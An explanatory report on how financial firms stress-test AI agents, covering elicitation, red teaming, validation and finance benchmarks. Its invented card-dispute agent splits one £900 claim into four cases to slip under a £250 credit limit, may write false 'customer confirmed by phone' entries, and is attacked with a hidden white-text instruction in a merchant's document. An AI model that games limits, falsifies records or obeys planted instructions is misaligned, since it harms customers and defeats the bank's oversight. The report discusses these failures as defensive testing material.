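# Stress-testing AI systems in financial institutions: how far firms should push models to discover what they can do

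## What is an AI stress test in a financial firm?

An AI stress test in a financial firm is an attempt to find out what an AI system can do, and how it goes wrong, under conditions harder than its daily work. The system is a model together with the instructions, data, tools and permissions that a bank, insurer or trading firm gives it. Testers may give the system the hardest cases they can find or put false documents in its files. They may also give it better tools than it will have in service, to see how much more it can do. The practice borrows from software security, from the companies that build AI models, and from banks' older habit of checking a statistical model before relying on it.

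The name causes some confusion, because people in finance use it for two other things as well.

### Three tests with one name

To most bankers a stress test is a capital stress test, an exercise that estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe economic scenario. Supervisors made it a standard tool during the financial crisis of 2007–09, after the capital ratios then in force had given little warning of trouble. A central bank writes a scenario in which, say, unemployment jumps and property prices collapse. Statistical models turn that scenario into loan losses and lost income over the next two to five years, and out comes a figure for the bank's remaining capital. AI need not come into it at all. The models in this exercise are measuring instruments, and the thing under test is the balance sheet. (Its design does hold lessons for anyone planning a testing regime for AI.)

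A hard test of one AI system produces a record of which tasks the system handled, which it failed, and what made it fail.

The newest use of the term covers scenarios in which AI disrupts many firms at once. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has called for stress tests of this kind. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors UK financial stability, examined what could happen to markets when many AI agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. It saw a risk of sharper price swings and more pressure on liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warned that if firms share the same few models, datasets and infrastructure providers, one faulty change can quickly spread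 to all of them. Supervisors elsewhere have similar worries. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three US regulators were asking banks, among other things, whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors were pressing banks for better recovery plans.

The rest of this report mostly covers the hard test of a single AI system. That test is incomplete without the many-firm scenario, because a trading agent could pass every test inside its own bank and still do damage on a day when forty other banks' agents sell on the same signal.

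### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. On its own, it can draft a letter but cannot send it. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. Developers can turn a language model into an agent by adding software, called a harness, that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to look up a transaction. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop runs until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it.

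Usage in the industry is looser than this. UK Finance, the UK banks' trade body, complained in its *Response to call for views* (2025) that "agentic AI" has no consistent definition, and firms apply the term to products with very different amounts of freedom. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) describes most current deployments as agents that need close supervision and handle a limited number of steps, such as submitting an expense claim. Mills sorts systems by what is left for the human to do. In order of increasing AI autonomy, the person operates the AI as a tool, works jointly with it, takes its recommendations and decides, only approves actions it has prepared, or only observes while it acts within agreed limits.

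In ordinary banking software, an auditor can find the line of code that handles a £20 refund request. An auditor can't do the same with an agent, because the code that runs its language model is fairly short and much the same whether the model is answering a complaint or writing a poem. How the model handles each task is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusted little by little until the output was what the model's makers wanted. Researchers can interpret parts of these numbers, but nobody can yet read through them and list what the model will do. The provider, the company that makes the model, also usually keeps the weights private, so the deployer, the financial firm that uses the model, cannot examine them.

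The specification is not much more help. A firm steers the model with instructions in plain English, which the model treats as more text to continue from. It follows them most of the time, but how reliably depends on everything else in front of it, including documents that strangers wrote. Most systems also pick each fragment of text partly at random, so the same case may come out differently each time it is run. Long tasks are less reliable still, because each step builds on the last. If an agent got each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors and no corrections, it would get a 20-step case right only about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). A firm can therefore learn how such a system behaves only by running it and watching.

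### A running example: the card-dispute agent

Suppose a bank builds an agent to handle disputed card payments. The bank and all the numbers are invented, but the work is ordinary. A customer writes in to say that the goods never came, that the shop charged twice, or that they do not recognise the payment. The agent looks up the transaction, asks the customer questions and decides which category of dispute applies under the card network's rules. It can give the customer a provisional credit while the case is open. It can also file a chargeback to claim the money back from the merchant's bank, but it must do so before the network's deadline. If the merchant responds with evidence, such as a signed booking, the agent reads it. The agent then closes the case or passes it to a member of staff.

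The ledger software blocks any credit above £250 per case unless a person approves it. This limit is in conventional code, so rewording a request cannot get £251 past it in one go. The agent is also instructed to treat everything a customer disputes about one purchase as a single case, but this rule is only in its instructions, not in code.

The agent's capability is what it can do when set up and prompted as well as possible. To measure it, the bank might take 100 closed disputes that its most experienced staff decided and count how often the agent reaches the same decision. Suppose it matches 70. Testers then let it search the network's rulebook, give it a calculator and allow it time to check its own work, and it matches 88. Elicitation is this work of drawing out a model's full capability, through better prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. A success shows that the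 agent can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do so in that set-up, so even 88 is best read as a minimum.

A system's propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation, as distinct from what it is able to do. Like any system that can write sentences, the card-dispute agent can type "customer confirmed by phone" into a file when no phone call took place. The bank needs to know how often it does this when the deadline is an hour away, the field is compulsory and the customer has not replied. The testers would build exactly that situation, run it several hundred times and count the false entries. Propensity depends on the situation, so a rate measured on a calm afternoon's caseload may be a poor guide to the agent's behavior in the hour before a deadline.

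Red teaming means deliberately looking for inputs or situations that make a system fail or cause harm. A red team at the bank might pose as a dishonest hotel and upload a booking confirmation with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, for any automated reader to close the case in the hotel's favour. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial test cases in which the system does the wrong thing the tester was trying to make it do. If the agent obeys the hidden instruction in 12 of 200 attempts, the rate is 6%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many dishonest hotels there are and how easily they can try again.

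Validation is an independent check that a model is sound and fit for its stated use. The validators may work inside or outside the bank, but they did not build the agent. They judge it against a particular job, such as handling consumer cards in English with credits up to £250, and may use the capability scores and the red team's findings. Their verdict should lapse when the job changes. Banks validated models long before language models existed, as part of model risk management, the rules and routines a financial firm uses to build, validate, monitor and limit its models. The US banking agencies revised their guidance on it in April 2026. FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026) lists validation and monitoring among its topics and asks banks to fit the effort to their size, complexity and model risk.

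### Two ways to be wrong about the agent

The bank could trust the agent with work that the agent cannot do reliably. A pilot might include 500 disputes, of which 480 are routine double charges and missing parcels. The agent gets 470 of those right. The other 20 are harder, such as when a hotel takes a deposit in euros, refunds part of it and then charges the card again at a different exchange rate. The agent gets 8 of these right. Its overall score is 478 out of 500, or nearly 96%, so the bank sends it all foreign travel disputes, where its success rate is about 40%. The bank then misses chargeback deadlines on claims it should have filed, and customers lose money they were owed. The pilot's results were accurate, but it included too few hard cases for the average to show the weakness.

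The bank might also not know that the agent can do something nobody intended. For example, a customer disputes £900 for four nights in a hotel and presses for a refund the same day. The ledger blocks any credit above £250 unless a person approves it. But the agent is able to open new cases, because some customers have several unrelated complaints. It opens four cases, one per night, and credits £225 on each. Each action is within its permissions. The bank had tested only whether the agent could break the £250 limit, and found that it could not.

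Misplaced trust is the more likely of the two errors to come to light on its own, because wronged customers complain. Case-splitting pleases the customer and appears in the log as four small, unremarkable disputes, so it could go on for months, until someone dishonest noticed that persistence works. A more careful accuracy test would not have found it, because accuracy tests measure how well the agent does its assigned job, and splitting cases was never part of that job. To find it, someone would have had to look for ways around the limit. They would then have had to find out the agent's propensity to split cases: how often it does so, and what sets it off.

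### How widely financial firms use AI and agents

The best recent figures come from the fourth edition of the Bank of England and FCA's joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but the regulators warn against reading too much into the rise because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between editions. Generative AI, which includes language models, now makes up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported.

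The questions about agents went to a smaller group, the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% have deployed agents and another 14% plan to within a year. What the agents may do is another matter:

| Use of agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support for human decisions | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for some actions | 22% |
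| Broad autonomy, with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The categories overlap, so a firm can appear in several rows. Only 16% use agents for automated messages to customers. No more than 9% use agents, or expect to within the coming year, for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

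In these figures, the card-dispute agent's degree of freedom, acting within rules and asking for approval above a limit, is already fairly common. But very few UK firms expect to let an agent settle customers' claims and move money soon.

These results are self-reported and come from a small sample of 105. The firms that finished a long questionnaire on AI may be the ones with the most to report. But a worldwide survey found the same broad pattern. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), firms reported wider use of generative and agentic AI than of older machine-learning methods, and four of the five most common uses were in the back office.

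Third parties supply 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey, and 53% of those that firms class as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Yet only 24% of firms say they deeply understand the third-party systems they use, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety, 凤凰网 reports. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. But only around half of the firms monitor their AI systems continuously, and about the same share test them for data leaks or review them at regular intervals, DIGIT reports.

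## Should firms probe a model harder than they plan to use it?

A bank can decide how hard to test an AI system separately from how widely to use it. Depth of probing is how far testers go beyond ordinary work by using harder cases, more attempts, better tools than the system will have in service, and people trying to trick it. Breadth of deployment is how many customers, how many tasks and how much money the live system handles, and which permissions it has. In November 2026 Microsoft's boss told a Commonwealth Bank conference to be ambitious but cautious with AI, according to The Queenslander's *Aussie firms cautioned on artificial intelligence* (2026). That advice is easier to follow if a bank tests the system ambitiously and deploys it cautiously.

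Testing a model more deeply takes staff time and computing power, but a bad result should harm nobody if testers work on a copy with invented accounts, whereas deploying it more widely puts real customers at risk. The FCA (2025) runs a "Supercharged Sandbox" for firms that are still experimenting and a separate service, AI Live Testing, for firms ready to use AI in live markets.

### Four combinations

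| Probing | Deployment | What the firm learns | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Narrow | How the system handles a small sample of ordinary cases | Shelving a useful system, or widening it later on thin evidence |
| Light | Wide | How it handles ordinary cases in bulk, plus whatever customers complain about | Harm to customers before anyone finds the weakness |
| Hard | Narrow | How it fails under pressure, and what it could do with better tools | Testing costs and delayed benefits |
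| Hard | Wide | How it fails under pressure, and whether the test results hold up in service | Too much trust in the tests, and faults that staff can't fix fast enough |

Firms can get stuck at light probing and narrow deployment, which looks like the safest combination. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) collects the views of 67 respondents, 15 of them regulated firms. Many firms described "Proof of Concept paralysis", in which a trial shows technical merit but goes no further because of regulatory uncertainty or a shortage of skills. A trial can also expand one team at a time without anyone repeating the tests, so that the firm ends up using a lightly probed model widely without having decided to.

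An episode in April 2026 came close to combining hard probing with narrow deployment. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model, which can find and exploit software flaws, to a few dozen firms. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest US banks, and officials encouraged them to run the model against their own systems. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) named Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley among the banks testing it internally. The banks were testing their own software for flaws rather than stress-testing Mythos. Still, the officials wanted banks to use the model's full strength internally while the public had no access to it.

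Probing a model hard does not by itself justify deploying it widely. Some of the FCA's respondents warned that a model can behave very differently in live use than it did during validation. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed a group of large firms in late 2025. APRA (2026) noted that firms using AI to find security flaws now struggle to fix them as quickly as they find them.

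### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot and what followed

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to sort incoming calls. It reversed the cuts the next month after a three-week review, according to Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. Information Age reported that the Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank apologised to the staff and admitted that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

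The bank wrongly forecast how many staff it would need once the bot was working. A red team attacking the bot would not have checked that forecast, but a longer trial might have, if the bank had kept all 45 people in their jobs and counted the calls that came back to them. Neither the bank's statement nor these reports describe how the bank had tested the bot, so the case doesn't prove that light probing caused the error. It is better evidence that a firm can cut the staff it falls back on before checking how many it still needs.

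Commonwealth Bank later described its methods in *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025). A staff member independent of the developer must review each model before deployment, and the method of review depends on the model's risk rating. The bank does not commit to adversarial testing in every case. AI applications "may undergo security testing, such as penetration testing" before launch, in which testers try simulated and real-world attacks on the model and the infrastructure around it.

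Commonwealth Bank's next large launch was more gradual. Companion, an assistant in the bank's app, answers questions about budgets, home buying and business cash flow. It does not make decisions for customers or give financial advice on regulated products. East & Partners' *CBA Launches Companion Agentic Assistant for Businesses* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the bank was testing it with employees and 10,000 business customers, and planned to add some personal customers before a broader release. In Commonwealth Bank's *Reimagining banking with CommBank Companion* (2026), Angus Sullivan, who runs the retail bank, called this "a deliberate and staged approach". The announcement is good evidence that the bank deployed Companion narrowly, but weaker evidence that the bank probed it hard, because it describes the testing as rigorous without giving any results.

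### What a pilot leaves out

A pilot tests a system only on the cases customers happen to bring. Suppose the invented card-dispute agent, which can get round its £250 limit by splitting one claim into several, does this only when a customer keeps pressing for a refund, and then only one time in five. If one customer in 200 presses that hard, the fault appears in one case per 1,000. A pilot of 500 cases then has a 61% chance of missing it (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61), yet at a bank with 100,000 disputes a year it would occur about 100 times. A tester who plays the persistent customer 20 times has almost a 99% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 0.99), but the difficulty is in thinking to test that kind of customer.

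Many of the FCA's respondents similarly said that all AI models have weaknesses that tests miss and that firms discover only in live use. A significant number wanted the regulator to promote rigorous stress tests, including tests with hostile inputs. Their support deserves somewhat less weight because 52 of the 67 respondents were not regulated firms, including consultancies and AI specialists that may hope to sell such tests.

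Other people will push the system even if the firm does not. APRA commonly saw attack routes such as prompt injection (slipping hostile instructions into text that a model reads), data leakage and the manipulation of AI agents. It also found gaps in firms' security testing. Employees were using AI tools outside approved controls, and many firms relied on written policies or on catching misuse afterwards. Customers also experiment, and iTnews' *CBA continues building out generative AI capabilities* reports that Commonwealth Bank had built a guardrail against jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its rules. On a panel covered in TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* (2026), Joey Melo, a red-team specialist at the security company CrowdStrike, argued that models' built-in protections are not enough because models are built to be helpful and are bad at refusing.

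The system also changes after the test. The FCA's respondents complained that providers continuously update large models in ways users cannot see, and APRA found little evidence of contract terms covering model updates. A new permission can matter as much as a new model. Suppose the bank lets its dispute agent update customers' phone numbers. A fraudster who talks the agent into changing a number may then receive the customer's security codes and empty the account through the ordinary app. Testers could have warned the bank if they had tried the agent with this permission beforehand. The plan for a model is likely to change, which is perhaps the most direct reason to probe beyond planned use.

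American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion column, goes further and calls traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for such systems. That seems too strong for a firm that can keep its model version and permissions constant, but it is a fair warning against treating one round of tests as final.

Underrating a model can also harm a firm and its customers. The dispute agent's score rose from 70 to 88 out of 100 once testers gave it better tools. A bank that stopped testing at 70 might keep the agent off work it could do well, and customers would wait longer for their money. According to the same column, a bank whose validation rules keep out defensive AI is "operating in a higher-risk environment with fewer tools", because attackers do not wait for validation. APRA, in a letter mostly about weak controls, also accepts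 that failing to embrace AI may leave a firm at a strategic disadvantage. A low estimate can weaken a firm's safeguards too, since a bank that thinks its agent cannot split claims has no reason to cap the number of claims the agent may open.

### Objections and replies

**Testers are scarce.** APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lack the skills and tools to assess AI, especially where agents are involved. Respondents to the FCA complained about the cost of validating each model, including computing. American Banker's *Banks should move forward on AI with eyes open to potential risks*, another opinion column, advises banks to experiment with AI carefully and with expert help, because its errors can be "lethal" in banking. It warns that smaller banks may struggle to afford the tools, and suggests that they collaborate to reach a "virtual scale".

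Firms can get some of the testing done by outsiders. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to Bessent that recommends bug bounties, which reward members of the public for reporting software flaws. The letter cites a US Department of Defense programme, launched in 2016, that found more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Engineers can usually reproduce and patch software flaws like these, but a language model's mistake that appears one time in five is harder to confirm and fix. Outsiders can widen the search, but the bank still needs someone who understands what they find. The objection therefore still largely applies to small firms, and the sensible response is to test a few important systems hard and accept lighter checks on the rest.

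**Records of known failures may be used against a firm in court.** Red teaming produces extensive records, which a customer's lawyers could use to show that the firm knew about a flaw and did nothing. The US lawyers Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke acknowledge in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that this discourages companies from writing things down. Kip Boyle, a security consultant on the panel that TechTarget covered, warned that a finding the firm chose not to fix could become a "smoking gun".

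Not testing also carries legal risks. David Patariu, an attorney on the same panel, said that an organisation that can't prove it tested will appear to have an inadequate security programme. Scott Giordano, another lawyer there, thinks red teaming is fast becoming a legal standard. In the US, lawyers can shield some of the paperwork from disclosure if they direct the tests in order to give legal advice. Eichen and colleagues suggest keeping this work apart from ordinary business testing, but they caution that the protection covers only the communications. Opposing lawyers can still ask employees what the system does. Secrecy therefore protects a bank less than fixing the fault or recording a good reason for accepting it. The objection is strongest against a firm that pays for a red team but has no budget for repairs.

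**Showing what a model can do creates pressure to deploy it.** An executive who hears that the agent matched the experts in 88 cases out of 100 may ask whether the bank still needs its disputes team. APRA's findings make this plausible. It saw boards that were strongly interested in productivity gains and relied too heavily on vendors' presentations. Many were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge management.

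But those vendors' presentations create the pressure anyway, and the vendors are unlikely to say much about failures. The firm's own test at least shows the 12 cases that the agent got wrong. It helps if the people who run the tests are not also responsible for the launch.

Test results can also make firms too cautious. Some of the FCA's respondents said that, without clear guidance, internal committees can focus too much on the worst case. One firm described an expectation that AI be nearly perfect even where it already does better than people could. A few respondents added that senior managers fear personal repercussions under the UK's accountability rules. The FCA responded by working with firms on live tests, which Jessica Rusu of the FCA called "the right step to enable the safe adoption of AI in industry". A simpler remedy is to give staff the same test. If forged booking confirmations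 fool the agent 6% of the time and staff 10%, the committee can compare the agent with staff, which is a better benchmark than perfection.

**If permissions are tight, what the model can do hardly matters.** Suppose the ledger limits the dispute agent to £250 a case and 40 credits a day. The agent can then pay out no more than £10,000 a day, however capable the model is and whoever is manipulating it. An engineer could write that daily cap far faster than a red team could explore every way of persuading the agent. On this view, the firm should spend its money on the limits rather than on testing the model.

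Much of this is right, and a firm that can close a gap in code should do so before it pays anyone to measure how often the gap causes the agent to fail. But the bank in the example had a limit per case and found out only by pushing the agent that it also needed one on the number of cases. Caps on payments also protect the bank's money better than the customer's, because an agent that wrongly closes a valid £900 claim pays out nothing and never reaches the cap. Permissions may also be looser than managers believe, since APRA found that firms had not yet adapted their identity and access controls to AI agents.

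Hard probing adds little for a tool that summarises public research for an analyst and has no access to accounts or customers. Such a tool may need only light checks of its accuracy. Firms have a much stronger reason to test well beyond planned use when a system moves money, decides claims or reads documents from strangers. They also have a strong reason when they expect to give the system more permissions soon, because testers can try those permissions out before any customer is exposed to them.

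## How do testers find the most a model can do in financial work?

Testers give a model a realistic task, list what a good answer must contain and run the model once in a plain set-up. Then they improve the set-up piece by piece and see how far the score rises, as the bank did with the invented card-dispute agent. Every improvement takes money or experts' time, and the final score is only the most these particular testers got out of the model.

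In April 2026, researchers at Handshake AI, which has its own network of professionals, published an unusually detailed account of such an exercise in investment banking.

### Writing the task and the marking scheme

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on the work of junior investment bankers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed marking, used to compare models. This one has 100 tasks and drew on 502 current and former bankers. Of these, 322 answered surveys about which work is common and valuable, 8 gave long interviews, and 172 spent more than 5,700 hours writing, solving and reviewing the tasks.

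Each author started from a job they had done at their own bank and phrased the request much as a senior colleague had. One task is to build a spreadsheet model of Datadog buying PagerDuty, another software company, that shows whether Datadog's earnings per share would rise or fall if it paid in cash, in shares or half and half. Each author then had to do their own task with the same files and tools that the AI would get, which took five hours on average and up to 21. Any firm writing its own tests should copy this step, because an AI's failure means little if the files lack a figure that the answer needs.

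The marking scheme, or rubric, is a list of pass-or-fail criteria, on average 150 per task. One criterion for a merger model requires first-year cost savings of $30 million, because the request gives a full figure of $40 million and says that 75% of it arrives in the first year. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10, from "nice to have" to "critical". If w is a criterion's weight, and p is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then:

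score = 100 × (sum of w × p) ÷ (sum of w)

Partial credit helps testers improve a set-up. A change may turn a useless answer into a nearly right one, and a test that counted only perfect answers would miss that improvement.

Nine models attempting 100 tasks three times each produce 2,700 sets of files, with about 400,000 criteria to check. Lau and colleagues used an AI agent as the grader, at about 50 cents per task. To check the grader, two bankers marked 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. The grader matched the settled verdict 88.2% of the time, while the two bankers matched each other 84.6% of the time. That comparison slightly favors the grader, since the bankers individually matched the settled verdict 90.9% and 85.8% of the time.

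The grader's mistakes also tend to raise scores. It passed 19% of the criteria that the bankers had marked as failed, and failed 7% of those they had marked as passed. If those rates hold across the whole benchmark, a reported score of 58% corresponds to a true score of roughly 53%.

### Improving the set-up

The plain first run gives testers a baseline. Lau and colleagues ran two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one from xAI, and two whose weights are public. All nine used the same general-purpose harness, OpenCode. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest, at about 58%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, at 29%.

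Testers should read the logs of that run before they change anything. With help from an AI model, Lau and colleagues looked for the earliest clear mistake in each of GPT-5.4's failed runs. In 41% of cases it was faulty code or spreadsheet formulas, and in 27% it was poor financial reasoning, such as adding cost savings to revenue. In 18% the agent gave up looking for data, and in 13% it made up figures. Some of these mistakes are easier to fix than others. In one run, requests for company filings failed with an error message that named the tool for listing available filings. The agent repeated a failing request four more times and then went ahead with one filing out of five. An engineer could make the harness call the listing tool automatically after such a failure, but there is no similarly quick fix for poor financial reasoning.

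**Better instructions** are usually the easiest thing to try. Lau and colleagues asked the bankers to add background knowledge that an experienced banker would take for granted, and guidance on layout. Both raised scores significantly, which shows that part of the shortfall came from missing knowledge that a firm can supply in writing. This takes experts' time, since the bankers had to write far more detailed requests than they would for a colleague. Testers also have to avoid giving away the answer. They could tell the dispute agent to "check the card network's deadline before replying", because that instruction applies to every case, but telling it "this one is a duplicate charge" would invalidate the test.

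**Better tools** can show whether a failure came from the model's reasoning or from the tools it had. In BankerToolBench, 11% of the commands that models ran in the terminal ended in an error, often because of a bug in code the model had just written. A ready-made spreadsheet tool might avoid some of these errors. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, added a calculator and a share-price lookup between versions 1.1 and 2 of its test of financial analysts' work. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), most leading models now use the calculator more than any other tool. The questions also changed between versions, so nobody can tell from the scores how much the calculator helped. To measure a tool's effect, testers should change only that tool. Engineers need time to connect and secure each tool, and a score reached with a tool that the live system lacks shows only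 what the system could do if that tool were added.

**A different harness** gives the same model another way of planning steps, handling errors and remembering earlier work. Lau and colleagues tried three with two models:

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6: score | Time per task | Cost per run | GPT-5.2: score | Time per task | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 53.2 | 12 min | $2.00 | 56.1 | 16 min | $1.10 |
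| OpenHands | 53.0 | 12 min | $2.60 | 54.5 | 30 min | $2.32 |
| Goose | 52.9 | 15 min | not available | 56.7 | 17 min | not available |

The choice of harness barely affected quality here, but with GPT-5.2 it doubled the cost. That result may not carry over to other harnesses, because all three are general-purpose and ran with default settings. A harness built around a bank's own templates and checks might make more difference.

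**A larger computing budget** lets the model reason for longer and call its tools more often. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) found that this often improved results, though some hard questions then cost more than $5 each. But a model can waste the extra budget. In one BankerToolBench run, an agent made more than 130 tool calls in 50 minutes, and many of them were repeated searches for shares that no longer trade. Testers can raise the budget in stages and stop when the score levels off.

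**Further training** is the most expensive step and the hardest for most firms, because it requires the model's weights or a provider that offers training as a service. Lau and colleagues trained two small open models on 80 of the tasks and tested them on the other 20. The smaller model's score rose from 1% to 13%, and the larger one's from 3% to 14% at best. Most of the computing went into generating practice attempts, which took 35 hours for the smaller model and 177 for the larger on a machine with eight high-end chips. Both models remained far behind GPT-5.4, and 20 tasks is a small test. Still, someone who had tested the smaller model only without further training would have concluded that it could do almost none of the tasks.

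### One success in k attempts, or k out of k

Language models answer partly at random, so testers can also run the same task several times. They can then report both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the chance that all k succeed, often written pass^k.

Suppose a tester runs a task n times and it succeeds c times, with n at least as large as k. The tester can estimate both figures by asking what would happen if someone picked k of those n runs at random:

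pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The tester calculates each figure separately for every task, then averages it over the tasks.

Suppose the dispute agent handles one awkward hotel claim correctly in 7 runs out of 10. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. In only one of these do all three runs fail, so pass@3 is 119/120, or about 99%. In 35 of them all three runs succeed, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 29%. Cubing the observed 70% would give 34%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average because a lucky sample raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

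Pass@k suits questions about capability, since one genuine success shows that the model can do the task. It also describes useful performance when staff can easily recognise a right answer, as with a reconciliation that must balance to the penny. Pass^k suits questions about reliability, as with customer disputes, where nobody at the bank will run a case ten times and pick the best decision. Pass@k never falls as k grows and pass^k never rises, so neither score means much unless the tester states k.

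GPT-5.4 passed an average of 16% of BankerToolBench tasks per run over three runs, and passed 13% of tasks in all three. If every task had the same 16% chance of success on each run, the model would have passed only about 0.4% (0.16³) in all three.

The published figures also imply that it passed roughly 18 to 22 tasks at least once. A 16% pass rate over 300 runs is 48 passes, and the 13 tasks it passed every time account for 39 of them. The other 9 passes must be spread over 5 to 9 more tasks, since it passed each of those once or twice.

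| GPT-5.4 on 100 tasks, three runs each | If every task had the same 16% chance | Actual results |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at least once | 41 tasks | about 18 to 22 tasks |
| Passed all three times | 0.4 tasks | 13 tasks |

The failures therefore cluster in particular tasks. GPT-5.4 could do a small group of tasks quite dependably and failed around 80 every time. Running those 80 again would probably have achieved little, and testers would have done better to change the instructions or tools. This clustering is fairly good news for a bank, provided it can tell in advance which group a new task belongs to. The kind of deal offers some guidance, since GPT-5.4 scored 64% on tasks about issuing shares and 42% on tasks about issuing debt, though there were only six debt tasks.

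Lau and colleagues counted a score of at least 80% as a pass. They chose that threshold after 21 bankers gave 172 ratings of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Work above the threshold was 3.35 times as likely as work below it to need no more than light edits. The bankers rated none of the work ready to send as it was, and only 2% of GPT-5.4's answers met every critical criterion. GPT-5.4 therefore scored 58%, 16%, 13% or 2%, depending on how strict the measure was.

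### Scores in autumn 2026

Newer models have superseded all nine that Lau and colleagues tested. Vals AI's Finance Agent test has more recent results, covering 81 models in October 2026. The questions in version 2 are about public companies' filings, at the level of a second- or third-year investment-banking analyst. Vals AI runs each model three times on 450 private questions, and three AI models mark the answers. Some facts or figures count as dealbreakers, and an answer that gets one wrong scores zero.

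| Kind of question | Best score by any model |
|---|---|
| Analysing earnings | 84.8% |
| Summarising and comparing filings | 83.4% |
| Extracting and calculating reported figures | 81.8% |
| Explaining share-price movements | 79.7% |
| Analysing disclosures | 74.5% |
| Adjusting reported figures | 60.5% |
| Valuing a company against its peers | 52.0% |
| Valuing a company against past takeovers | 49.8% |
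| Financial modelling | 34.5% |

Five different models lead at least one of these categories, so no single model does as well across them as the column suggests. The best overall score was 65.4%, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The top score is about 10 to 15 points lower on a stricter measure that gives credit only when an answer passes every check. The drop is given as a range because Vals AI reports the top result on that measure as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another.

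Version 2.1 soon replaced this test. In Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, Claude Fable 5.2 led on 19 November with 69.5%, about one percentage point ahead of Gemini 4 Neon.

Scores on another benchmark have risen faster. In January, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The best agent completed 24% at the first attempt. By September, the best agent completed 71.3% of the 160 banking tasks at the first attempt, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* (2026). The two figures cover different sets of tasks, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of improvement, but progress has clearly been fast. Mercor sells custom evaluations and access to banking experts, which gives it a reason to present the tests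 as important and experts as necessary to close the remaining gap.

The tasks in APEX-Agents are also fairly short. Lau and colleagues, who have a competing benchmark, report that its banking tasks take a human 1.4 hours on average and that only 17% require the model to produce a file. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tested models on 21 private-equity and investment-banking tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average. The best set-up used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting and met 57.6% of the criteria. Leading models often did correct calculations on the wrong inputs, or found evidence that should have changed the decision and did not act on it. These errors are harder for a reviewer to spot than bad arithmetic because each calculation is correct.

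### Why a public score does not settle what a firm's own system can do

Scores depend heavily on the set-up, even when two tests appear to cover the same skill. Muse Spark 1.2 had the best financial modelling score in Finance Agent version 2, at 34.5%. The same model scored 57% in Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), where agents build whole spreadsheet models from files they are given. That put it 44th, and the leader scored 76.7%. The Excel test gives agents tools to write and recalculate a workbook, and its marking has no dealbreakers. A manager who saw only one of the two top scores might dismiss AI for financial modelling or trust it too much.

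The format of the answer also affects the score. Each task in the Excel test comes in two versions. In one, agents fill in a template, which Vals AI marks cell by cell. In the other, they build the workbook from scratch and can earn partial credit. Grok 4.5 scored 38% with the template and 67% without it. A bank that requires its own templates would care mostly about the lower score.

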